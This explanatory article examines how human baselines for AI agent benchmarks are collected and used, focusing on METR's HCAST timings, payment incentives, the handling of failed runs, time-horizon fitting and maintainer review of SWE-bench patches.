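# Human baselines for AI agent benchmarks: what small comparisons with developers can and cannot show

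## What a human baseline is and what it is used to claim

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that software runs in a loop with tools such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A human baseline measures how people perform on a benchmark's tasks, for comparison with the agents' scores. For programming tasks, it usually comes from a small number of software developers.

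Readers may use the same four or five human attempts to support several claims that each need their own evidence: that a task is possible, that it takes a professional an hour, that agents now outperform developers, and that agents make kinds of mistakes that developers do not.

### The parts of an agent benchmark

In an invented task, an agent must fix a small company's Python booking program, whose weekly report puts bookings made near midnight on the wrong day. The agent receives a copy of the code and written instructions to correct the dates, add a test that would have caught the fault, and leave the layout of the exported file unchanged because another program reads it. The time limit is two hours.

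The task consists of the instruction and the criteria for success. The environment is the isolated computer system where the work happens, including the code and anything else the agent may use. The harness is the software around the model that passes it the task, runs its tool calls (the commands the model writes) and enforces the limit. When the agent stops, a scorer examines the result. Here it runs hidden tests on the dates and the file layout, and checks that the new test fails on the old code. A run is one attempt at one task by a person or an agent, and a trace is the record of the run's messages, commands and tool results.

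Names for these parts vary. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from a company that makes the models, calls a run a "trial" and a scorer a "grader", and uses "harness" for both the software that administers the tests and the software that lets the model act. The guide also notes that a score reflects the model and its harness together, so the same model may score differently in different software. It also distinguishes the outcome from the agent's report of it. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

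Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and an agent passes 55 of them. That score alone doesn't show whether the agent did well, because the other 45 might be tasks that any competent developer could finish in a morning, or tasks that nobody could finish from the instructions given. A later rise to 65% would also be hard to interpret. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) argue in *BRIDGE* that an improvement may come entirely from short, routine tasks, with no progress on the long ones, so equal gains in score can reflect quite unequal gains in practical ability.

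Even the 55 passes may include errors, because a benchmark's scorer can pass an agent that did not do the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose airline section includes impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Its scorer counted those tasks as passed if the database was unchanged at the end. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Faults can also lower scores. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section.

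Zhu and colleagues therefore want benchmark developers to publish the results of a trivial agent and of something other than AI, which in practice mostly means people. The trivial agent's result is a floor, which shows how much of a score requires no ability. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of psychology experiments that agents complete in a web browser, gets its floor from a program that presses random valid keys. To compare the rest of a score with what people can do, someone has to measure how people perform.

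### Where the human figures come from

The most direct way to get a human baseline is to recruit people, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, did this with professionals for its task suites and used its researchers' estimates where it had no runs. Fresh runs let researchers control the conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people across many cognitive abilities, recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Fully matched conditions also include the same available information, scoring and time budget, which is the limit on time, money or tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for a run.

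Other baselines come from work that people had already done for their own reasons. SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, takes its problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code. Each problem has a fix that the project's maintainers accepted into the program. Other benchmarks use contest records. MLE-bench compares agents' entries with the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions on the site Kaggle, and Cybench, a set of security puzzles from hacking competitions, lists how long the first team took to solve each one. These records are cheap and often show serious effort, but they are selective. The accepted fixes are only the attempts that passed review, and the first-solve times come from the fastest team rather than a typical one.

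A benchmark can also borrow results from published studies. Most of the human figures in CogArena come from data that the original experimenters released. No person had completed CogArena's own versions of the experiments, so Fernandez and colleagues rightly make no claim about how agents compare with people on CogArena, because part of any difference might come from the way they rebuilt the experiments. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reduces that problem by reproducing published methods and scoring them inside the benchmark, so agents try to improve on a result that the benchmark's developers have measured. Still, no researcher worked under the agents' limits, and the paper lists the lack of a human-researcher baseline as its main gap.

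Finally, experts can estimate how long a task would take. SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks, sorts its tasks by how long they would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code, in bands from under 15 minutes to over four hours. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with longer tasks, two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled user. These estimates can look the same as measured times in a table because both are given in minutes.

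A human baseline needs a description as well as a number. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the conditions of the human test and any important differences from the AI test. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another reference point. The same details would help readers of a programming benchmark.

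### Four claims about one task

Suppose four developers who have never seen the booking program each attempt the task once. Three pass, after 25, 40 and 95 minutes. The fourth corrects the dates but reaches the two-hour limit without adding the new test. An agent attempts the same task 20 times and passes 11 times.

A single pass shows that the task can be done. The company's own merged fix would provide most of that evidence if it passed the scorer. Anthropic recommends a reference solution of this kind for every task, since it proves that a solution exists and that the scorer accepts it. Anthropic also says that when a frontier model fails every one of many runs, the task is usually broken. But whoever wrote the merged fix may have known things that the instruction leaves out. For example, if the hidden tests looked for the new test in a folder that the instruction never names, the company's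 fix could pass while a careful newcomer failed. To show that the instruction is sufficient, someone who has seen only what the agent sees has to pass. One such pass is enough, but a failure leaves the question open.

A claim about time is harder to support. A benchmark table might give "about 40 minutes", the median of the three successful runs, but that figure leaves out the developer who did not finish. If she counts as slower than the other three, the median of the four is halfway between 40 and 95 minutes, or about 68. Both calculations are valid, but the first describes how long the task takes those who succeed, and the second how long it takes everyone who tries. The figure also depends on who does the task, since the program's author might need only ten minutes. The merged fix is almost no help in estimating time, because a repository shows when code was added but seldom how many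 hours it took.

Three of the four developers passed this task (75%), compared with 11 out of 20 for the agents (55%). If one more developer had failed, the human figure would have been 50% and the order would have reversed. A claim that agents score above or below people therefore needs enough people that one person's result could not reverse it. It also needs a stated group, such as professional Python developers new to the code, and matching conditions for people and agents. A conclusion about programming, rather than about one fault in one booking program, also needs many tasks.

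The claim that agents fail in a different way from developers is the hardest to support, because the evidence for it comes from failed runs, and the developers have only one to the agent's nine. Suppose the agent changed the layout of the exported file in six of its nine failures, and no developer did. That would suggest a difference, but a single failed human run cannot show how developers typically fail, and better baseliners leave fewer failures to study. The scores record all ten runs simply as fails, so someone has to read the traces and sort human and agent failures by the same criteria. Even then, the reason for a failure may remain unclear. The fourth developer may have forgotten the test, or she may have decided to spend her last minutes on the dates.

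A related claim is easier to establish, and readers can mistake it for this one. *OSWorld 2.0* compares which tasks are hard for people with which are hard for agents, and finds that the two only partly overlap. For instance, a person can easily close a moving pop-up window, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots cannot do so reliably. Researchers can establish this difference in difficulty without a record of any person failing, but it does not show how people fail when they do.

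The source of a baseline limits which of these claims it can support at all.

| Source of the baseline | The task can be done | It takes a person a certain time | Agents score above or below a stated group | Agents fail in a different way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs | Yes, from one pass | Yes, for people like those timed | Yes, with matched conditions and enough people and tasks | Only with enough failed runs and records of them |
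| Existing human work | Yes, if the work passes the scorer | Rarely: contests may keep times, repositories keep dates | Only where weaker entries survive too, as on a leaderboard | Rarely, since most failed attempts are lost |
| Borrowed results | For the original version of the task | For the original version | Only if the two versions are equivalent | Only if the original study released detailed records |
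| Experts' estimates | No | Roughly | No | No |

### What makes a comparison small

A small comparison here means one with roughly one to ten people, often with one or two runs per task. The number of people is easy to confuse with the number of runs per task. If ten developers each take a different ten of a benchmark's 100 tasks, they produce 100 runs but only one per task. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had two people attempt each task, which is more than many benchmarks have. By contrast, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a large sample that is demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample suits tests of general abilities, but few of its members could repair the booking program, so a benchmark for programming agents has to draw on a narrower and better-paid group.

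The small numbers are mostly due to the cost of paying people. A baseline with 100 tasks, three runs per task and four hours per run takes 1,200 hours, or about seven months of one person's full-time work. At $100 an hour, that costs $120,000, on top of the cost of building the benchmark, which can already be large. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, estimate that each of the 110 office tasks in their benchmark took an average of around 9 to 18 hours of expert work to create, or roughly 1,000 to 2,000 hours in total.

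Longer runs cost more, so human data tend to be scarcest on the hardest tasks. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) had at least three people time themselves on each task, except for the "Hard" problems from LeetCode, a programming exercise site. For those, it used published estimates because of the cost.

People also cannot repeat a task the way an agent can. A developer who has found the midnight fault knows where it is, so a second independent run requires a second developer. An agent normally starts each run with no memory of the last, so 20 runs need only 20 times the computing of one. This is why a benchmark paper may compare many agent runs per task with one or two human runs.

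Each new benchmark requires another human study at full expense. Liu and colleagues consider this impractical, and propose predicting human completion times from which models pass which tasks. They calibrate the prediction on METR's tasks, for which human times exist, and then apply it to benchmarks without exact timings. The resulting times, given in human minutes, are statistical estimates rather than measurements of experts, and perhaps no person has attempted the tasks under timed conditions.

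## How human runs are collected and turned into a reference number

The human times that *BRIDGE* uses for calibration come from METR, which gathered many of them for HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. METR also uses these times to calculate an agent's time horizon, the length, in human working time, of tasks that it predicts the agent will complete half the time. Errors in the human times therefore affect the time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress.

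### Recruitment, pay and recording

METR hired contractors to attempt the HCAST tasks. Its advertisement for the work, *Contractor Software Engineers*, required no particular credentials. METR instead judged applicants' skill from a paid sample task, which it expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. Kwa and colleagues describe the baseliners as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

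The advertised pay was $100 an hour plus bonuses for success and speed. Suppose baseliners take four hours on average to do a task. Anyone who completes it receives a bonus of $50 for each of those four hours, or $200, and the fastest person to complete it receives a further $400. If the fastest person takes two hours, they earn $800, or $400 an hour. Someone who completes the task in five hours without being the fastest earns $700, or $140 an hour. Someone who works for eight hours and fails earns only the basic $100 an hour, unless everyone fails, in which case the baseliners share the bonus.

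Such bonuses encourage people to work quickly, which is useful when measuring how long tasks take, but they also discourage people from persisting with a task that is going badly. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. The advertisement also mentions a recent pay rise, so some HCAST baseliners may have worked on different terms.

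Baseliners worked in Vivaria, the platform METR also used to run its agents, and generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. They could use the internet but not language models. They could take breaks whenever they liked, and METR stopped the clock during breaks. METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating, and it discarded attempts where someone had used a forbidden AI tool.

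METR's researchers also watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had half forgotten, such as how to set up port forwarding (a way to route network traffic). A "ten-minute task" may therefore include only a few minutes of work on the problem itself. The fixed part of this overhead matters much less on tasks that take several hours.

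For tasks that take seconds, the overhead would make up most of the measured time. METR therefore used a different method for SWAA, a set of 66 single-step tasks such as choosing which file probably contains a password. METR employees answered these in a custom web application, and timing started only after they had read the general instructions. METR had written 71 tasks but dropped those that more than one baseliner failed, so the human results affected which tasks are in the benchmark as well as the time assigned to each.

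Human and agent runs no longer always use the same platform. The original human times were collected on Vivaria, but in January 2026 METR moved its agent runs to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect of the change, METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure.

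### Counting the attempts

Rein and colleagues (2025), who introduced HCAST, report 563 attempts by 140 people, about four each. Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks in their paper on time horizons and kept 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460 (62%). The other 170 or so were not all failures, because METR also removed attempts with problems such as the use of AI tools.

The same paper elsewhere gives a total of 558 attempts, again with 286 successes, which would be 51%. The larger total includes attempts at RE-Bench, research tasks on which people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. A "human success rate" from this paper could therefore be either figure, and neither is exactly the rate at which developers who followed the rules completed HCAST tasks.

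A success on HCAST means that the person reached the task's target score. Many tasks are scored pass or fail, but some give a score between 0 and 1, and for those METR chose a threshold. The baseliner worked towards that threshold, and METR applied the same one to the agents. A stricter threshold would turn some successes into failures and make the others take longer, so the recorded time depends on the threshold as well as the task.

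*Think Fast* (June 2026) reports a larger collection of 733 human attempts, of which 495, or 68%, were correct. It does not de-duplicate participants, so someone who took part more than once may count as several people, and the number of different people is unclear. Ten attempts by one unusually quick person are much weaker evidence about developers in general than ten attempts by ten people. HCAST reports attempts and people separately, which avoids this ambiguity, at least for the suite as a whole.

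### From several runs to one task length

METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times from successful runs. For three runs, this means multiplying the three times together and taking the cube root. One very slow run raises this average less than it would raise an ordinary mean. Kwa and colleagues chose it because human times on a task vary roughly by factors (half as long, twice as long) rather than by a fixed number of minutes, and because it predicts agents' success better. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that using the ordinary mean would raise the averages by about 25%.

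METR leaves failed runs out when it calculates a task's length. Suppose five developers attempt a task. Three finish, in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two give up after 8 hours. The geometric mean of the three successes is the cube root of 24, or 2.9 hours. If the other two count as 8 hours each, the geometric mean of all five is 4.3 hours. That is a minimum, because those two had not finished when they stopped. The published length of 2.9 hours would therefore be at most two thirds of the typical time for the whole group.

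Counting failed attempts at the time they stopped doesn't always work, however. If the same two people had given up after 20 minutes, the mean would have been 1.2 hours, less than any of the successful developers needed. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early, handles this better. It treats an attempt that stopped at 20 minutes as evidence only that the person needed more than 20 minutes. According to METR's note, this approach would increase its estimates of task length. But the standard version assumes that people who stop are otherwise like those who carry on, and a developer who stops after 20 minutes may well have quit because the task looked hopeless.

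There is a reasonable defence of METR's practice, since the aim is to estimate how long a task takes someone with the skill to do it. If a web developer spends eight hours on a GPU programming task and fails because she has never written code for graphics chips, we learn little about how long a GPU programmer would need. Kwa and colleagues say that a substantial fraction of the human failures seemed to have causes that do not apply to agents, such as a lack of expertise, an interruption or boredom. They also had a practical reason, since estimating how the chance of success grows with time on each task would take many more runs.

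The defence of dropping failed runs is weaker when people with the right skills also fail. Some tasks need a lucky guess about where a fault lies, so the people who finish are partly those who guessed well. Luck shortened their times, and an agent faces the same odds. Kwa and colleagues accept that dropping failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, which understates what agents can do. They expect the largest effect on long tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeeded. To separate lack of skill from bad luck, someone would have to review the recordings and decide why each person stopped.

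The human failures matter even more when comparing agents directly with people. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners in the same way as for agents and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid the baseliners for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because of the payment scheme.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared agents with those human results to find the task length at which an agent's success rate crosses that of the baseliners. For Claude Opus 4.5, the crossing came at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The analyst did not take this number literally, and concluded in a later discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, that Claude had roughly caught up with METR's existing baselines, which is a weaker claim than matching well-motivated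 engineers. If such engineers would do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the crossing falls to 35.9 minutes. Because one plausible assumption about motivation changes the measure this much, we cannot use it to determine whether agents have reached human level.

### Tasks without a measured time

When no baseliner attempts a task, or everyone who does fails, a METR researcher estimates its length, perhaps with an expert's advice. The estimate may draw on the times of similar tasks, or of quality-assurance runs, in which people checked that a task worked but did not follow the full baseline procedure. In the original study, 21 of the HCAST tasks had only an estimate.

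Such estimates are most common among the longest tasks. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Only 5 of those 31 have measured human times. The previous version had 14 tasks of that length, 6 of them with measured times.

Even the five may not show how long people took to finish the tasks. The suite contains exactly five RE-Bench tasks, and METR set their length at eight hours because people had eight hours to work on them. If these are the same five, no HCAST task of eight hours or more in the suite has a length based on people finishing it.

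A small check on SWE-bench Verified shows how far estimates can differ from measurements. Kwa and colleagues had baseliners attempt four tasks that annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes. The baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. On two tasks estimated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, within the estimate. The annotators were estimating times for an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, which the baseliners lacked, so the estimates and measurements are not fully comparable. Six tasks are also too few to give a reliable correction. But no single multiplier would correct the estimates, because they were much too low for newcomers on the easy tasks and about right on the harder ones.

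### How errors in human times reach the time horizon

METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's time horizon and β (beta) describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the agent's predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

For a task as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and the agent has a 50% chance of success. If the horizon is four hours and β is 1, its chance on a one-hour task is 80%. METR fits h and β to the agent's passes and failures across the suite.

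The formula uses only the ratio of t to h, so if METR's human times were all double the correct values, every agent's horizon would be doubled too. The growth rate of horizons would not change, because earlier and later agents would be wrong by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon because of a different shared error, from the choice of tasks. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, so an easier or harder sample raises or lowers every model's horizon together.

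Errors that depend on the length of the task can distort the trend too. With the annotators' times for SWE-bench Verified, the horizons of models from late 2023 and 2024 doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think part of the difference arose because the annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the later improvement look steeper. A similar problem could now affect long tasks. If the estimates for those tasks are systematically wrong, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, a point that METR's note on limitations credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

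Random errors make a single run or estimate an imprecise measure of a task's length. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) compared successful runs on the same task with each other, and compared estimates with measured times where it had both. About 80% of single runs fell within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. For a task that really takes four hours, a single run could easily take anywhere from 80 minutes to 12 hours. Averaging more runs reduces the error. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of three runs should fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length in 80% of cases.

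In a large suite, many of these errors cancel out among tasks of medium length, but the tasks with the longest recorded times are a biased selection. A task that really takes eight hours is more likely to appear among them if its recorded time is too high than if it is too low. When a strong agent completes a task recorded as taking 20 hours that would really take people eight, the fitted curve overestimates the agent's horizon. METR therefore thinks that the noise inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. It probably lowers the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five, because some tasks recorded as short are really long, and agents fail them.

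METR tried to measure the size of the effect in two ways. It first capped every task at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. It then added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without any error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, error in the human times made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon.

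The published margins of error do not account for uncertainty in the human times. Time Horizon 1.1 gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval (a range computed so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies) from 170 to 729 minutes. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing new samples of tasks and agent runs from its data, but it keeps each task's human time fixed, even when that time is an estimate.

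Dropping failed runs makes long tasks look too short, and random error biases their times in the opposite direction. Nobody has measured both biases well enough to know which is larger. Most of the longest tasks now have estimated times, which aren't directly affected by dropping failed runs, but a researcher who bases an estimate on similar tasks with measured times may carry over the bias in those. METR has warned since May 2026 on its latest-results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

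### What a report should disclose

Readers can see the effects of pay, dropped failures and estimated times here because METR published the details. For most benchmarks, they depend on whatever the developers chose to report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists what developers should report, with both a minimum and a fuller standard. It was written for chemical and biological tests, but its authors expect it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity.

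The minimum standard covers the number of participants, their qualifications, suitable statistics on their performance, the time they were allowed, and the resources they could use. A report that calls participants "experts" should also give their field and their level of education or experience. The fuller standard adds how the testers recruited and motivated participants, how long participants spent on a typical question, and how uncertain the human results are. It also requires a reason for the choice of statistic and an account of anything that could have biased the sample or weakened the results, such as recruitment from a single research group or signs of poor motivation. All of this should appear in the report itself, even if another organisation ran the human study.

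The item on motivation is there for a safety reason. If people make little effort, the human baseline is too low, and a model that beats it may seem more dangerous than it is. The item is meant to prompt disclosures like METR's that its pay scheme encouraged people to give up.

STREAM deals mainly with scores, so a programming benchmark that reports human times also needs to report how it treated failed runs when averaging and how long each person who failed worked before stopping. It needs to show, by task length, which tasks have measured times and which have estimates, because the overall share of measured times can be high even when few of the longest tasks have human data. In METR's first study, 148 of 169 tasks (88%) had human baselines. In Time Horizon 1.1, 16% of tasks of eight hours or more have them.

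Companies do not consistently meet even the existing standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports on leading AI models with the STREAM criteria and found noticeable differences. It suggests that developers could improve their reports with fairly little effort by using STREAM as a checklist and copying the best parts of each other's reports.

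## Which people serve as the comparison, and what help they have

A report that follows the STREAM standard describes the people in its human baseline, but the benchmark's developers still choose who they are, and that choice can change the measured human time more than tenfold. For the booking program, they could recruit adults from the general public, professional programmers who have never seen the code, or the company's own staff. Each group gives a legitimate measure of "human performance", and an agent could perform much better than one group and much worse than another.

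### Adults, professionals and maintainers

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* aims to use a representative sample of adults to place an AI system along the whole range of human ability. For each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, it would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 adults could repair a booking program. An agent that repaired it would outperform the other 990 and score at the 99th percentile, but so would a trainee programmer who needed two days. An employer would therefore learn almost nothing from the percentile, even though it is correct.

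Professionals' results depend on how well they know the particular code as well as on general skill. Kwa and colleagues call this knowledge "context", meaning information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. A maintainer, who looks after a program and decides which changes go into it, may remember a similar fault, know which file to open, and know whether the organisation prefers a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR's baseliners were highly skilled, which shortened their times, but they had much less context than an ordinary employee, which lengthened them.

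Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of context on real work. They took five recent issues (requests for a fix or change) from one of METR's repositories and split one that contained two unrelated jobs, which made six tasks. They recorded how long the maintainers took to resolve the issues and gave issues to outside contractors, though they report contractor times for only four tasks. Maintainers then marked the solutions as they would a colleague's work. A solution scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

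| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 76 min |
| Reweight runs in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | about 5.5 | 93 min |
| One half of the split issue (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14 | 64 min |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

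According to the paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers. The low end comes from the one contractor whose solution was not ready to merge, so a finished version would have taken longer. The other three ratios all divide by a maintainer time of five minutes, so they are sensitive to small errors in that time. If the maintainer had needed seven minutes for the missing-file error, the ratio would fall from 16 to about 12.

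The extra time contractors needed varies much less than the ratios do. They took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than maintainers on every task, so the data fit a fixed period of about 80 minutes for learning the code at least as well as they fit a constant multiplier. These explanations give very different estimates for long tasks. If the extra time is fixed, a job that takes a newcomer eight hours would take a maintainer nearly seven. If newcomers instead take 12 times as long, roughly the average of the four ratios, the same job would take a maintainer 40 minutes. One of the two remaining tasks took a maintainer 235 minutes and could have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but it has no contractor time.

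The difference matters for time horizons because METR calculates them mostly from newcomers' times. Kwa and colleagues ran three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) on the same issues and found that their success rates were reasonably consistent with the contractors' times but not with the maintainers'. Adding the comments took a maintainer about five minutes, yet no model completed the task in some 30 runs. That failure would be surprising for a five-minute task, but it is roughly what those models' horizons predict for one that takes 93 minutes. The researchers suggest that a time horizon corresponds better to the work of a person with little context. A handful of mostly short tasks cannot show whether this also holds for current models, which have far longer horizons.

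A similar time also doesn't mean a similar difficulty. The contractors often didn't know the tools or techniques in the code, and had to find out what DVC was (a program that tracks versions of data) or remind themselves how bootstrapping works. The models consistently knew such things, but appeared to struggle with the wider context of a working codebase.

Context also affects how well people judge other people's code. When several contractors scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers. A benchmark that relies on human reviewers therefore has to choose one group of people to do the work and another to score it.

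### Merged patches as a human baseline

Existing human work can also serve as a baseline when maintainers judge it. In a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and asked whether they would merge various patches (sets of changes to the code). Agents had written 296 of these, and most had passed the benchmark's automated tests. Another 47 were the original human patches, which the projects had merged before the benchmark existed. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but METR did not tell them which.

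The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human patches (68%), although the projects had merged all 47. On average, they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections probably concerned details on which reviewers differ. They also had to judge old versions of the code without the automated checks they would normally run.

METR treats 68% as the rate at which these reviewers accept good work, and divides the agents' acceptance rates by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Without this step, disagreements among reviewers, which affect human work too, would lower the agents' scores. After the adjustment, the agents' scores from maintainers were still about 24 percentage points below their scores from the automated tests on average, compared with about 35 points before it.

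The human figure used as the divisor is an estimate from 47 decisions. If those decisions are independent, its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80% by the Wilson method, a standard way to compute an interval for a proportion. The model with a raw score of 34% could then have an adjusted score from 43% to 63%, before allowing for uncertainty in the 34%. The true range is probably wider, because only four people made the decisions and one strict reviewer could lower the results of many of them. METR notes that its published intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human figure.

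METR's main finding holds despite this problem. Its two published gaps imply that the agents averaged about 58% on the automated tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of their patches, counting those that failed the tests as rejected. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points with a human rate of 54% and about 29 points with a rate of 80%. In both cases, a good deal of work passes the automated tests that maintainers would reject, but the size of the gap is much less certain than a standard error of 2.7 points suggests.

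The 68% does not measure how often developers succeed, because the baseline leaves out rejected attempts. METR says it is not comparing people and AI under equal conditions, since each agent had one attempt while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the merged code. On the other hand, METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. A fair comparison would mix the agents' patches with single, unrevised attempts by developers new to the issue, and maintainers might well accept fewer than 68% of those attempts.

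### Tasks chosen because a developer went wrong

Selection can also work in the other direction. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents also write insecure code in situations where developers once did. In each of its 105 C and C++ tasks, a developer had added a feature or change that introduced a memory-safety vulnerability, a fault in handling memory that an attacker may be able to exploit.

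To find these moments, the researchers started from 4,993 known vulnerabilities. An automatic search of each project's history found plausible origins for 1,632 of them. For each of these, the researchers took a program that triggers the vulnerability and ran it on the code before and after the suspected change. They kept the 254 cases in which the fault appeared with that change. Checks for working tests and suitable difficulty reduced these to 105. An agent receives the code from before the change and a description of the change that does not mention security.

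The best combination of agent and model, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced a correct and secure solution in 23.8% of tasks. The human score on this measure is zero, because the benchmark includes only tasks where a developer introduced a vulnerability. If we ignore security, the human score is 100%, because the benchmark counts a solution as correct when it behaves like the developer's own patch in the project's tests. Both human scores follow from how the benchmark was built, so neither is evidence about how well developers program.

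To estimate how often developers introduce vulnerabilities, researchers would also need to know how many comparable changes introduced none. The rate would be about 1% if the 105 cases came from a total of 10,000 changes and 21% if they came from 500, but the benchmark would contain the same cases either way. Other developers who attempted the 105 tasks today would probably score above zero, since some of the original mistakes must have been due to temporary lapses rather than the difficulty of the task.

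Chen and colleagues also scanned the patches with a tool that looks for risky patterns in code. They found that 4.9% of the agents' patches were correct and free of the original vulnerability but triggered new warnings. When they excluded warnings that the developer's patch also triggered, the figure fell to 2.6%. They take this as a sign that developers introduce fewer security issues than agents. But the calculation includes only warnings triggered by the agents' patches, so it leaves out any that only the developer's patch would trigger. In addition, about half of the warnings the researchers checked by hand were false alarms.

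SecureVibeBench can still show whether agents avoid a mistake that a person is known to have made, which is what it was designed to test. Its results are misleading only if someone uses them as a general ranking of agents and developers.

### Developers who will not work without AI

Many developers now write code with AI tools, so a description of a baseline also has to state what help people had. People who attempted HCAST's tasks could not use language models, while those who attempted RE-Bench's could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues warn may have raised the human scores. METR's time horizons thus combine tasks that people did without AI and a few for which they could use it.

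A study can compare three conditions: a person alone, a person with AI, and AI alone. Comparing a person alone with AI alone shows whether an agent could replace the person on a whole task. Comparing a person alone with a person who has AI shows how much the tools help, which researchers call uplift. Comparing AI alone with a person who has AI shows what the person still contributes. An agent may do better than unassisted developers and still do worse than developers who use the same model, so a claim that agents have "passed" developers needs to specify whether those developers had AI.

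Two of these comparisons need people who work without AI, and such people are becoming hard to find. METR (2026) described this problem in a February update on its experiments with open-source developers. In the first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). A second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first. As before, developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

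In METR's later study, some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the reluctance, but METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

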